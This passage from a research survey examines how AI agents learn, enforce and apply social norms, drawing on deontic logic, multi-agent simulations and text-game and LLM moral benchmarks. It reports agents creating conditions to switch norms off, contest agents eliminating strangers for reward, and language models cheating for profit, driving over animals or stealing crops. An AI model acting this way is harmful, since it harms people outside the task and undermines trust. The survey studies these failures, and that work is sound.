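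Logical rules can also be added while the robot is working. At the third step of each episode in one test, Waldner and colleagues added a duty to return the cube to its starting cell. They also reset the sign so that any permission to use the centre lapsed. The cube was in the centre at that point in 152 of the 400 episodes, and in 114 of these the robot had moved it out by the next step. The robot returned the cube to its starting cell in 82.3% of all episodes.

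But the logic can apply only the exceptions it contains. A fire alarm or a patient calling for help could also justify overtaking, and no list will cover every case, though people judge many of them without one. Exceptions can also have exceptions of their own. For example, perhaps the robot with the drug should still not squeeze past someone on crutches. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* observes that designers often have to write norms by hand, and that finding the reasons that suspend or restore a norm may be even harder. The thesis proposes an algorithm that extracts these reasons from data, but the rules then depend on training data again.

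An agent can also exploit exceptions. The thesis studies norm avoidance, which includes cases where an agent itself creates the condition that switches a norm off. For example, a robot that may overtake only when it carries emergency drugs has a reason to keep some in its tray just so that it can overtake.

When two norms conflict, ranking them produces a decision but can hide an earlier mistake that caused the conflict. In Neufeld's example, penalizing a parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital would be pointless. But if a robot has to rush because it set out late, a penalty might teach it to leave earlier. Neufeld's method treats both cases as full compliance.

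### Duties after a violation

Some duties arise only because the agent has already broken another. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it fails, ought to order supplies. Duties of this kind are called contrary-to-duty obligations, and they cause trouble for standard deontic logic, as the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963. Write *b* for "the robot bumps into someone" and *c* for "the robot calls a nurse", and suppose four things are true:

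1. O(¬b): the robot ought not to bump into anyone.
2. O(¬b → ¬c): it ought to be that if the robot bumps into nobody, it does not call a nurse.
3. b → O(c): if it bumps into someone, it ought to call a nurse.
4. b: it has bumped into someone.

Statements 1 and 2 imply that the robot ought not to call a nurse, O(¬c), while 3 and 4 imply that it ought to, O(c). Standard deontic logic treats this as a contradiction, although the instructions make sense. Rewriting statement 3 as O(b → c) removes the contradiction, but the rewritten statement follows from statement 1 and so adds nothing.

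Plain temporal logic has a related weakness, because "never bump into anyone" stays false after one collision, however the robot behaves afterwards. LTL2Action ends the episode at that point. Kasenberg and Scheutz's violation cost works better, since it is lower for a recording with one collision than for a recording with five. Neufeld acknowledges that the Pac-Man method would penalise an agent equally for making amends and for doing nothing, and suggests grading the penalties.

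Defeasible deontic logic can directly express a norm with a fallback, such as "stay out of the centre cell, but if you enter it, leave." Waldner and colleagues used such a rule, and the logic worked, but the robot's perception was poor. In 68 of the 129 cases where the rule required the robot to leave the centre, the cube was not there. A hospital robot with similar errors would repeatedly call nurses about collisions that had not happened.

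### From sentences to formulas

Hospital staff are unlikely to write temporal logic, so researchers use language models to translate ordinary sentences into it. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) uses the formal language's grammar to restrict what the model can write, and *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) adds statistical guarantees that the translation is correct. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) replaces the large model with a small classifier that can run on a robot. The classifier builds the formula by answering questions with fixed answer options, and it also handles propositions and temporal patterns it wasn't trained on.

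With such a tool, a nurse could give the robot a new rule in a sentence. Even if the translation is correct, the robot still needs a detector for each term, and the rule will omit whatever the sentence left out, such as the emergency drug. Somebody also has to state the norm. On Bicchieri's account, people mostly follow norms without thinking about them, so the staff may not mention a norm until the robot has broken it.

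## Multi-agent simulations with unfamiliar partners

When the robot breaks an unspoken norm, someone may complain, glare at it or block its way. These sanctions give the robot evidence about the norm and help keep it in force, since a social norm lasts only while people expect each other to follow it. New partners can therefore change which behavior is right, even if the building, the task and the robot stay the same.

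Economists study cooperation with the public goods game, in which a player's earnings depend heavily on what the other players do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses a version in which each of four players gets 20 tokens a round and chooses how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, whoever put it there.

| One player's choice | Payoff if the other three contribute everything | Payoff if the other three contribute nothing |
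|---|---|---|
| Contribute all 20 tokens | 32 | 8 |
| Keep all 20 tokens | 44 | 20 |

If everyone follows a norm of contributing everything, each player ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20. But a player who follows it alone ends up with 8, and a player gains 12 by breaking it while the others follow it. In a variant of the game, players can enforce the norm by paying 1 token to take 3 from someone else, so the other three need to spend only 5 tokens in total to make free-riding unprofitable.

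A norm reward that gives a fixed score for contributing doesn't depend on what the other players do. A robot's own conduct also affects the norm. For example, if visitors find that the robot always gives way, they may stop giving way to it.

### Learning to enforce a rule

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put learning agents together in a simulated world, where they had to learn both to obey a rule and to enforce it. Eight agents at a time gathered berries of 24 colours. Each berry earned 4 points, but one colour was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it an agent started to earn only 1 point per berry. The delay made the cause hard to identify, and groups without a rule never learned to avoid the poison.

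Other groups had a taboo against eating the poisonous colour. An agent that ate it became visibly marked to the others. Anyone who hit a marked agent with a "punishing beam" gained a net 15 points, and the offender lost 35. Hitting an unmarked agent cost the attacker 20 points. The taboo therefore added an immediate penalty to the delayed loss of 3 points per berry. The agents first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then got better at hitting marked ones, and only then began to eat fewer forbidden berries.

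In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), some groups had an additional taboo on a harmless colour, called a silly rule. These groups broke more taboos early in training but fewer later, and they avoided the poison better. Midway through training they also earned more in total, even after subtracting the losses from punishment, though this advantage did not last. Some groups with only the useful taboo relapsed into punishing unmarked agents, but groups with the silly rule did not. Köster and colleagues attribute the benefit to practice, because an extra rule gives agents more opportunities to learn how to enforce rules in general.

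The agents' skill at enforcing a pointless rule therefore transferred to enforcing a useful one. But the environment made this easy by marking both kinds of offender in the same way. The agents only had to learn to hit whoever was marked, and never had to judge whether an act broke a rule. They would have to make that judgement in a setting such as a hospital, where people who jump a queue carry no visible mark.

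### Learning the rule from who gets punished

The agents of Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, have to work out for themselves what the group disapproves of. They share a public record of sanctions. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, the record shows what it saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire counts as approval. Each agent trains a classifier on this record to predict *p*, the probability of disapproval, and then receives an extra reward whenever it punishes someone:

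+α if p ≥ 0.5, and −β if p < 0.5

In most of the experiments, β was twice α. The agents got no bonus for complying with the norm themselves, but they learned to comply because being zapped lowered their reward.

The threshold of 0.5 can turn a weak habit into a firm rule. Suppose agents happen to take 6 out of 10 opportunities to zap those who plant red berries. The classifier learns that *p* is 0.6, every agent earns a bonus for zapping red planters, and the habit grows. If they had started at 4 out of 10, each zap would have brought a penalty and the habit would have faded. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

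In one game, berries of a given colour grow faster the more of the field they cover, so the agents do best if they all plant the same colour. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green. Agents with the classifier were more likely to agree on a colour and earned more reward than agents without it, although they zapped each other about as often. But some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred, because chance events early on established the norm and enforcement then kept it in place.

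The researchers also had to stop the classifier from learning after a certain point. When they let it continue in a game about cleaning a river, the group's reward rose quickly and then fell. They suggest this may be because, once punishment has suppressed a behaviour, that behaviour disappears from the training data and the classifier forgets that the group disapproves of it.

Freezing the classifier prevents this forgetting but also stops the agent from learning the customs of its next group. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that stored sanctions could help agents adapt to differences in driving between cities, but they kept each group of agents together throughout training. Counting silence as approval would also be a problem for a real robot, because nurses too busy to complain would appear to approve of whatever it did.

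### Joining a community that already has rules

Oldenburg and Tan did test a newcomer. In their simulated world, three experienced agents live among apple trees beside a river that gradually gets dirty. They follow five norms, such as a duty for cleaners to clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty. The newcomer considers 68 possible norms, each of which it initially thinks unlikely. It watches what the others do and updates its belief in each norm by Bayes' rule:

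P(norm | action) ∝ P(action | norm) · P(norm)

The newcomer can infer norms without sanctions. It estimates how likely an action is under a norm by working out how an agent pursuing its own interests would act if that norm were in force. For example, if someone walks around ripe apples on another agent's land, a norm against taking them becomes more probable.

Within 300 steps, the newcomer had learned an average of 83% of the real norms with at least 95% confidence. Earlier methods that learn from trial and error needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the roughly 13 norms it had accepted were real. Some of the false norms came from coincidences. Because the cleaner kept the river fairly clean, the newcomer never saw anyone move while the river was more than 55% dirty, so it concluded that moving at such times was forbidden. It also often concluded that the farmer had no duty to pay the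 cleaner, although this was a real norm. Paying was hard because the farmer had to run after the cleaner.

In another experiment, Oldenburg and Tan replaced agents one by one as they died. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations died out even when agents lived for 600. Each obligation applied only to certain roles, so a new agent could learn it from just one older agent. The agents also chose again every ten steps which norms to follow, and often abandoned an obligation halfway through.

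The newcomer assumes that everyone else already knows and shares the norms, so it doesn't have to work out what each agent believes. This assumption is misleading if the others are newcomers too. When Oldenburg and Tan put three learners together without any established norms, each treated the others' tentative behaviour as evidence of existing norms. They converged on a shared set of norms, many of which served no purpose. Two delivery robots that arrived on a ward together could similarly convince each other of a rule unknown to the nurses.

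### Contests with strangers

Melting Pot, a collection of simulated worlds, tests whether agents can cooperate with partners they have never met. Researchers train a group of agents in one world, then mix them with unfamiliar agents there. In resident mode, the trained agents are the majority and have to cope with a few unfamiliar ones. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to fit in. Some of the unfamiliar agents act only under certain conditions. For example, some clean a river only when others are cleaning it.

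*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition that used four of these worlds and 51 held-out combinations of world and strangers. Of the 23 teams in the final evaluation, eight beat the best existing baseline. The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each world, including rules for telling its own agents from strangers, and used no learning.

A team's score was the average reward of its own agents, and teams with high scores often left the strangers with little. In one recording, two agents from the same team eliminate the only stranger and then divide the territory between them. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that future contests should also measure how the strangers fare. They also suspect that the final tests were too similar to the practice ones, and note that the top two teams excelled in a few worlds but did very badly in others.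 The contest therefore shows that agents can earn rewards among unfamiliar partners, but not that they treat those partners well.

A successor contest tested language-model agents in worlds described in text. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes its five settings: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance, and contestants on a reality show. All 25 teams had to use the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and could change only the program around it. The organisers scored the agents on 14 held-out scenarios.

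The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). In one scenario the average was close to 0.9, but in most it was below 0.5. Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each setting with the skills they thought it required. Agents did worst where they needed to persuade others, follow conventions, negotiate, coordinate or discourage antisocial behaviour. Each of these requirements lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The reality show setting, in which contestants play a series of games and talk between rounds, combined three of these requirements. The lowest-scoring agents were typically weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

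An agent's success also depended heavily on its partners. The agent that ranked first in the main evaluation came last when the five best agents and a simple baseline played against one another. Such rankings are noisy, but a drop from first place to below the baseline suggests that the agent's strategy worked only with certain partners. Several participants reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios than in the final ones, so Smith and colleagues caution that overfitting may explain some of the poor results. Because the contest used a small model from 2024, its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

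### Groups of language models

Teo's experiments suggest that at least one family of language models responds to sanctions differently from people, and so would be unsafe to use as a stand-in for them when testing whether a robot follows social norms. In the public goods game described above, allowing people to punish each other raises their contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens. Teo ran the game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, and punishment lowered final contributions in all of them, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

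Part of the explanation may be that the models punished the wrong players. In three of the six model sizes, agents who contributed more received more punishment. People in some societies do this too, often in retaliation, but the models did it unprovoked. The largest model mostly punished low contributors, as enforcement requires, yet its final contributions fell slightly. Teo warns that the targeting pattern was unstable and that the parser recorded unreadable answers as zero punishment. Even so, a robot that practised among these agents would learn little about how people respond to enforcement.

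Good examples had more effect on language models, though only while the examples were present. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, put GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in groups of ten for a similar game. In groups without programmed partners, contributions tended to decline over ten rounds. One partner programmed to always give everything stopped the decline, and two reversed it. The researchers then told each agent that it would play a single round with nine strangers, and let it keep only a summary of its beliefs. Overall, agents that had played with the generous partners gave no more than the others. The exception was GPT-4.1, which gave more if it had played with two generous partners and everyone's contributions had been public.

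Hu and colleagues interpret this as the agents complying with the norm without adopting it. The result shows that interacting with cooperative partners, unlike training on a moral reward, left the models unchanged. But it doesn't show that the agents misunderstood the norm. People who follow the kind of conditional norm Bicchieri describes might also give less to strangers if they had no reason to expect generosity in return. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to tell the agents that the strangers were generous too and see whether contributions recovered.

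### When to adopt a local norm

There is a good case for agents that adapt to the people around them. In Oldenburg and Tan's simulation, groups that followed the five norms earned more and kept more of their apple fields alive than groups without norms. The Concordia agents lost points where they had to follow conventions, and a robot that always passes on the right gets in the way in a building where everyone else passes on the left. But adapting also led the agents in the berry study to settle on blue berries.

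The risk depends on the norm's purpose. If the norm coordinates behaviour, as with passing on one side, copying the majority is usually right whatever the majority does. But if it protects someone outside the group, the group's agreement is much weaker evidence that a behaviour is acceptable. Suppose all the porters on a night shift take noisy trolleys through the ward, and none of the staff object. A robot that learns from sanctions will learn to treat this as acceptable, because the sleeping patients disturbed by the noise cannot sanction anyone. Asking the patients would be the equivalent of measuring the strangers' rewards in Melting Pot.

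An agent can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to learn from one accepted violation. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that a certain short cut is allowed. A teammate who takes the short cut will get away with it 90% of the time if it is allowed and, because checks are imperfect, 30% of the time if it is forbidden. Seeing the teammate get away with it should raise the agent's estimate from 5% to about 14%, which is far too low to justify copying. The agent can learn even less from what a team lets pass if the team checks less. In a team that hardly checks anything, forbidden short cuts might succeed 80% of the time, and the estimate should then rise only to about 6%.

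One compromise is to let an agent adopt new restrictions on slight evidence but require strong evidence, or a person's approval, before it drops one. This would make it harder for bad habits to spread while still letting a robot learn to be quieter on a hospital ward than in an office. The drawback is excessive caution. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer accepted about nine norms that did not exist, including one that would have kept it standing still beside a dirty river.

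## Norm models trained on broad text and used as a reward

Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer had to work out every norm from scratch, whereas a person starting work on a hospital ward already knows most of the relevant norms from school, other jobs and stories. A normative prior, which is a norm model trained on text about many kinds of situation, gives an agent a similar head start. The hypothesis is that it will transfer better than a reward learned from demonstrations of one task.

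There are good reasons to expect a norm model trained on broad text to transfer better than one trained on office recordings. Stories describe bad conduct as well as good, so they include violations that considerate office staff never commit. They don't all come from one building, so the reward can't come to depend on its floor plan. They also cover situations that office recordings don't show, such as waking someone who is ill.

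### Lessons from a comic strip

Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, trained the *Goofus & Gallant* classifier. They took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the two boys' names with pronouns, and trained several language models on half of the sentences. The best model, a version of BERT, classified 90.8% of the other half correctly. Twenty people given the same task matched the strip's labels 81.8% of the time, so the classifier may have learned something about how the strip is written as well as about manners.

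They then tested the classifiers on two other kinds of text: *Plotto*, a 1928 book of plot ideas for writers, and summaries of science fiction series and films. Crowdworkers labelled the events, and the researchers discarded those the workers disagreed on, leaving 555 fairly clear cases from *Plotto* and 445 from the summaries. The first column below is calculated from the published precision and recall.

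| Text | Always guessing the commoner label | BERT, trained on the strip | XLNet, trained on the strip | Best result after further training on the new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Plotto* | about 74% | 74.1% | 54.3% | 83.8% |
| Science fiction | about 63% | 65.0% | 73.1% | 87.4% |

Al Nahian and colleagues later reported accuracies of 83% and 85% on the two new texts without retraining, but the original results reach that level only after further training on labelled examples from those texts. Without that training, BERT did no better on *Plotto* than a program that always gives the same answer. Its predictions still carried some information, since their correlation with the labels was 0.34 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.82 on the comic strip. It is also hard to know in advance which model to use. BERT did best on the strip but scored barely above the guessing rate on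 science fiction.

### Three small worlds

Al Nahian and colleagues used the classifier, without retraining, to guide agents in three worlds described in text. The agent chooses from a list of commands, and the classifier's input is a crowdworker's description of the chosen act. In Playground World, a child gets ready for a team game and can help or interrupt teammates. In Superhero World, the agent has to stop a bank robbery, and beating an informant and shooting the robbers is quicker than asking questions and persuading the robbers to surrender. Clerk World is the post office, where the agent loses the reward for one form each time it helps a customer.

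Write A for the classifier's "acceptable" number and U for its "unacceptable" number. The researchers tried three ways of combining them with the task:

1. Multiply the task reward by the first number: R = R_task × A
2. Multiply the task reward by the difference: R = R_task × (A − U)
3. Re-rank the actions (policy shaping) by multiplying the policy's score for each one, L, by the difference: L′ = L × (A − U)

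All the agents earned the full task reward in the first two worlds. In Playground World, about 40% of the actions of agents 1 and 3 were considerate ones that the task didn't require, while an agent with only the task reward learned to skip them. In Superhero World, the task-only agent favoured the violent route. Agents 1 and 2 almost always took the peaceful one, but agent 3 preferred it less consistently. In Clerk World, only agent 3 helped customers to any extent, and it earned about 40% of the best task score.

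The formulas explain some of this. Both routes in Superhero World lead to a task reward, so multiplying by the norm score can give the peaceful one a higher reward. Helping a customer earns no task reward, and zero times any norm score is zero, so agents 1 and 2 got no reward for it. That doesn't explain agent 1's good deeds in the playground, which earned no reward either. Re-ranking by multiplication also has a side effect, because a policy's scores can be negative. If L is −2 and A − U is −1, the new score is +2, so an act that both the policy and the classifier score negatively moves up the ranking.

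The classifier's own scores are more worrying. These are averages over the descriptions of each act:

| Act | "Acceptable" | "Unacceptable" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 | +0.163 |
| Avoid the team meeting | 0.359 | 0.211 | +0.148 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 | +0.127 |
| Join the team meeting | 0.334 | 0.244 | +0.090 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 | +0.035 |
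| Get the robbers to surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 | +0.015 |
| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 | −0.024 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 | −0.086 |

The classifier rated annoying teammates as more acceptable than not, and walking south as worse than beating someone. Unfamiliar subject matter can't fully explain these ratings, because the researchers designed Playground World to resemble the comic strip.

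The wording of the descriptions is a likelier cause. The researchers retrained agent 2 in Superhero World with one of three sets of descriptions at a time, keeping the rest of the world the same. With two of the sets, the agent strongly preferred the peaceful acts. With the third, the classifier mislabelled some acts, and the agent mixed peaceful and violent ones. A hospital robot with this kind of norm model could behave differently depending on whether its software described a manoeuvre as "went past the bed" or "squeezed past the patient".

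### Adventure games with a moral score

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea from these tiny worlds to 25 commercial text adventures from the 1980s, which have 1,838 locations in total. Annotators spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking every morally significant act, grading harmful acts from 1 to 3. The games' points are a poor guide to conduct, since 17.2% of the actions that earned points in expert players' walkthroughs were immoral.

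The annotations were only for scoring the agents, so the agents needed another source of norms. Hendrycks and colleagues used a language model trained on short everyday scenarios from ETHICS, an earlier collection of moral judgements. The model takes a bare sentence such as "I take the lamp" and returns a score for how immoral the act is. If the score passes a threshold, the agent subtracts 10 from the action's estimated value, which in effect bans it. The researchers also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward instead, and replacing the norm model with the true annotations.

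| Source of norms | How the agent used it | Harm per episode | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Learned norm model | Penalty in the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Learned norm model | Ban on actions | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| True annotations | Penalty in the reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| True annotations | Ban on actions | 0.13 | 3.52% |

Banning acts based on the learned model's judgements cut harm by 39% with almost no loss in task performance. The same ban with perfect judgements cut harm by 96%, so most of the remaining harm came from the norm model's mistakes rather than from how the agent used it. On a hard test of everyday moral questions, the model was right only 63.4% of the time. Even with perfect judgements, a penalty in the reward worked less well than the ban, though a larger penalty might have done more. One advantage of the penalty is that it can take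 account of what an act led to, whereas a ban has to judge the act beforehand.

These agents completed less than 4% of the games on average, so they met few of the situations that the annotators had marked. Zero harm is also not the right target for an agent that plays to the end, because even the expert walkthroughs, which take few unnecessary immoral actions, have a harm score of 14.12.

### A broader judge

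*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) used more data than earlier work. It introduced Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. The judgements came from several existing collections, including the part of ETHICS that Hendrycks and colleagues had used.

A larger dataset may still be unrepresentative. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) doubts that anyone could say what a good sample of moral situations would look like, and objects that Delphi's data mix different kinds of judgement. Delphi responds "It's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy and "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee as a Mormon. The first is medical advice that holds in any country, while the second is a rule for members of one church. A reward built on Delphi would turn both into the same kind of number, without indicating which judgement should change when the people involved are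 different.

Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, tried Delphi in the Jiminy Cricket games. Delphi has 11 billion parameters and was too slow to run at every step, so they used it to train a model about a hundredth of the size that proposes actions. They trained the small model on transcripts of other games and weighted each example by 1 − P(bad), where P(bad) is Delphi's estimate of the probability that the act was wrong. An act with a P(bad) of 0.9 therefore had a tenth of the weight of an act with a P(bad) of 0. The resulting agent, GALAD, seldom has harmful actions to choose from.

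On a version of the harm score that ignores severity, GALAD scored 1.26, 15% lower than the 1.48 of the agent guided by ETHICS. It also completed slightly more of the games, 3.76% against 3.39%. The 25% reduction that Ammanabrolu and colleagues report is in harm per unit of progress.

They also tested a smaller version of Delphi as a norm reward by subtracting a penalty for unacceptable acts from GALAD's task reward. Completion fell to 2.45% and harm rose to 1.53. They attribute this to the difficulty of optimising two objectives at once, which makes training noisier. The result fits the earlier ones, since in both of the larger experiments the same kind of norm model worked better when it restricted or shaped the agent's choices than when it was a term in the reward.

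The annotations used for scoring also contain errors. When Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed crowdworkers 210 annotated moments in context, the workers agreed with the annotators about whether the act was good or bad only 67% of the time. The annotators had labelled acts without regard to circumstances, so breaking into a house was always labelled bad. A norm model that correctly took the circumstances into account could therefore be marked wrong.

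### MACHIAVELLI and the benchmarks since

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark from 2023, has 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes, labelled for deception, killing, stealing and other violations. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) reran the benchmark's original agents on ten of the games. One of these agents, the "artificial conscience", lowers the estimated value of acts that a language model predicts to be harmful throughout training. They compared it with a method that leaves the trained agent unchanged and blends its choices with a norm classifier's during play.

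| Agent | Game points | Violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 |
| Task reward only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Artificial conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 |
| Blending during play, half weight on norms | 15.6 | 100 |
| Blending during play, full weight on norms | 11.9 | 95 |

The artificial conscience reduced violations by about a third and points by 7%. Blending at half weight reduced points by almost half and violations only slightly. Blending looks weak partly because each blended agent avoided only one kind of wrong, and the table averages across the agents. At full weight, the killing score fell from 162 to 50 for the agent that was steered away from killing. Blending has the advantage of not requiring retraining, so the robot's owner could change the norms on the day of the move, though the hospital might then get few deliveries.

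Mujtaba and colleagues' classifiers give the strongest evidence so far that a norm model can carry over to new stories. They were trained on some games and tested on others, where they averaged 88.8% accuracy. However, all the games came from one publishing platform and were labeled under one scheme.

Both benchmarks are still in use, mostly to test language models that play the games directly. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) reused the Jiminy Cricket games and their harm labels. Without hints, GPT-5 got 37.8% of the way through the games on average, with a harm score of 17.2. With the official hint booklets, it got 70.0% of the way, with a harm score of 21.8. These harm scores aren't comparable with those from 2021, because the models had up to 500 steps and got much further. But progress alone doesn't determine harm. Without hints, Grok 4 made less progress than GPT-5,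 at 31.2%, but had a much higher harm score, at 30.4.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests overseers on MACHIAVELLI by having them score each action the agent is considering. In one game, *Pendragon Rising*, this reduced violations from 30.0% to 8.2% while the agent kept 76% of its unconstrained reward. That loss of reward is larger than in the Jiminy Cricket experiments, where agents hardly progressed and so had little to lose.

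### Knowing a norm and applying it

Today's language models were trained on far more text about human conduct than Delphi was, so coverage is less of a problem for them. They can act as well as judge, but when they are working on something else, they can fail to apply a norm they have learned.

In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) introduced MoralSim, in which nine language models played repeated games where cheating is rewarded. The games were presented either without any moral context or as business decisions with a moral side. In one scenario, the model runs a company that can win customers by training its product on data that violates users' privacy. Every model made moral choices more often in the moral setting, but the size of the increase varied widely. The share of moral choices rose from 32.8% to 76.3% for GPT-4o mini, and from 0%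 to 7.9% for Qwen 3.

Wording mattered much less than it did for the comic-strip classifier. When Backmann and colleagues paraphrased the prompts for two of the models, moral scores changed by about 2 percentage points on average. The situation mattered more. Models behaved worse when low earnings could end the game, and some behaved worse when the other player cheated. Most behaved best when cheating would hurt a business partner and worst in the privacy scenario, where cheating hurts people outside the game. A delivery robot with the same tendency would be more considerate to the nurse waiting for a parcel than to the patients it passes on the way.

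A low score in MoralSim could mean that a model overlooked the moral issue, or that it noticed the issue and preferred the money. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. Language models drive tractors on a farm and try to harvest as much corn as they can. When an animal is in the way, the autopilot stops and asks the model whether to drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually takes 2 of about 200 units of fuel. In half of the runs, the prompt also stated that the driver's morality would count towards the score, without defining morality or mentioning animals.

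| Model | Animals driven over, with the moral instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

All of the models steered around rocks, which damage the tractor, so they understood the controls. Fuel was not a serious obstacle either, since GPT-5.6 Terra spared nearly every animal and still brought in the most corn. The models' written reasoning suggests that they had the relevant knowledge all along. Claude Haiku 4.5, when given the instruction, reasoned that a pig "is a living creature" and that a moral agent would avoid harming it. In the same encounter without the instruction, it called the pig "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free".

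HarvestBench's result is the reverse of NormGym's, where models mostly failed because they didn't know the arbitrary rules. Any large body of text contains the norm of sparing animals, so HarvestBench's drivers learned it from broad data, but whether they acted on it depended on a line in the prompt.

The prompt also contained four points about how the tractor works, which were enough to undermine that line even though none mentioned animals. Without them, Claude Sonnet 5 drove over about 3% of animals instead of 18%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 4% instead of 39%. Irrelevant text of the same length had no such effect on Gemini, so length wasn't the reason. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that operating instructions lead a model to answer as a machine operator instead of as a moral agent. A real delivery robot's prompt would consist largely of such instructions.

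Reasoning before answering also made a large difference, but only in combination with the moral instruction. With the instruction in place, switching reasoning off raised the share of animals Claude Haiku 4.5 drove over from 4.5% to 94.3%. Without it, reasoning made a difference of at most 8 points in the two models tested. Reasoning seems to help a model pursue whatever it takes its objective to be, which may be profit. This may help explain why two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, had the lowest moral scores in MoralSim, which gave its players no explicit goal.

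Models stole about as much corn from a neighbour's field with the instruction as without it. Brazilek and colleagues point out that the autopilot stopped and asked about every animal but never about the theft, which was only an option in a list of destinations. If that is the reason, there is a case for keeping the norm model separate from the agent. A separate judge would have to score the trip to the neighbour's field as well as the treatment of animals, regardless of what the agent was attending to. HarvestBench did not include such a judge, so this is a guess.

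### Broad against narrow

None of these experiments tests the original hypothesis directly. A direct test would compare two norm models in the same environment, one trained on broad text and one on demonstrations of a single task, with the agent using each in the same way.

GALAD comes closest, because Delphi's training data include the ETHICS scenarios and much else. But both norm models in that comparison learned from text. Delphi is also much larger, and it influenced which actions the agent proposed, while the ETHICS model blocked actions after they were proposed. Other details had bigger effects than the choice of norm model. When Ammanabrolu and colleagues kept the ETHICS model and changed only the game transcripts used to train the agent to propose actions, harm rose from 1.48 to 2.16, about three times the gap between the original ETHICS agent and GALAD.

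The comic-strip experiments lack a similar control. Further training on a few hundred examples from *Plotto* or science fiction raised accuracy by 10 to 14 points over the best result without it. But Frazier and colleagues gave this training only to classifiers that had already learned from the strip. A classifier trained on the new examples alone would have shown whether the strip contributed anything.

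The evidence does support a narrower claim, that norm models trained on broad text recognise many plain wrongs, such as killing and stealing, in stories they weren't trained on, and that agents using these models do less harm. In the hospital, such a model would probably be better than one trained on the office recordings at recognising that a robot shouldn't wake a patient. But it is unlikely to have learned which side of the corridor the nurses walk on, and a few days of recordings from the ward would help more with that than another million sentences.

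## Language-model agents trained on moral rewards in one setting and tested in others

The language models in HarvestBench had learned from text that people should spare animals, but several spared them only when a line in the prompt mentioned morality. Some researchers therefore try to train the behaviour into the model. They write a moral reward by hand for one small environment, train the model on it, and then test the model in environments with different payoffs, wording or subject matter.

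Because the researchers wrote the reward, they know it is correct, and they can often work out what it would be in the test environments. The model gets no further training in those environments, so the experiments test policy transfer. If the model behaves badly there, it has learned the wrong rule from a correct reward, like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin.

### One game for training, four for testing

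Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma 2, a small language model with 2 billion parameters, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect:

| Model's choice | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 points each | Model 0, other player 4 |
| Defect | Model 4, other player 0 | 1 point each |

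Defecting earns the model one more point than cooperating and the other player three fewer, whatever the other player does. In the main experiments the other player was tit-for-tat, a program that copies its partner's last move. The prompt contained the payoffs, both players' previous moves, and the question of which choice would achieve the highest score. It used the names "action1" and "action2" for the choices so that the model couldn't rely on training text about the prisoner's dilemma. The model had to answer with one of these names and give no reasoning.

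The researchers trained separate copies of the model on four rewards:

- **Game:** the model's own points.
- **Deontological** (based on duties): −3 for defecting if the other player cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
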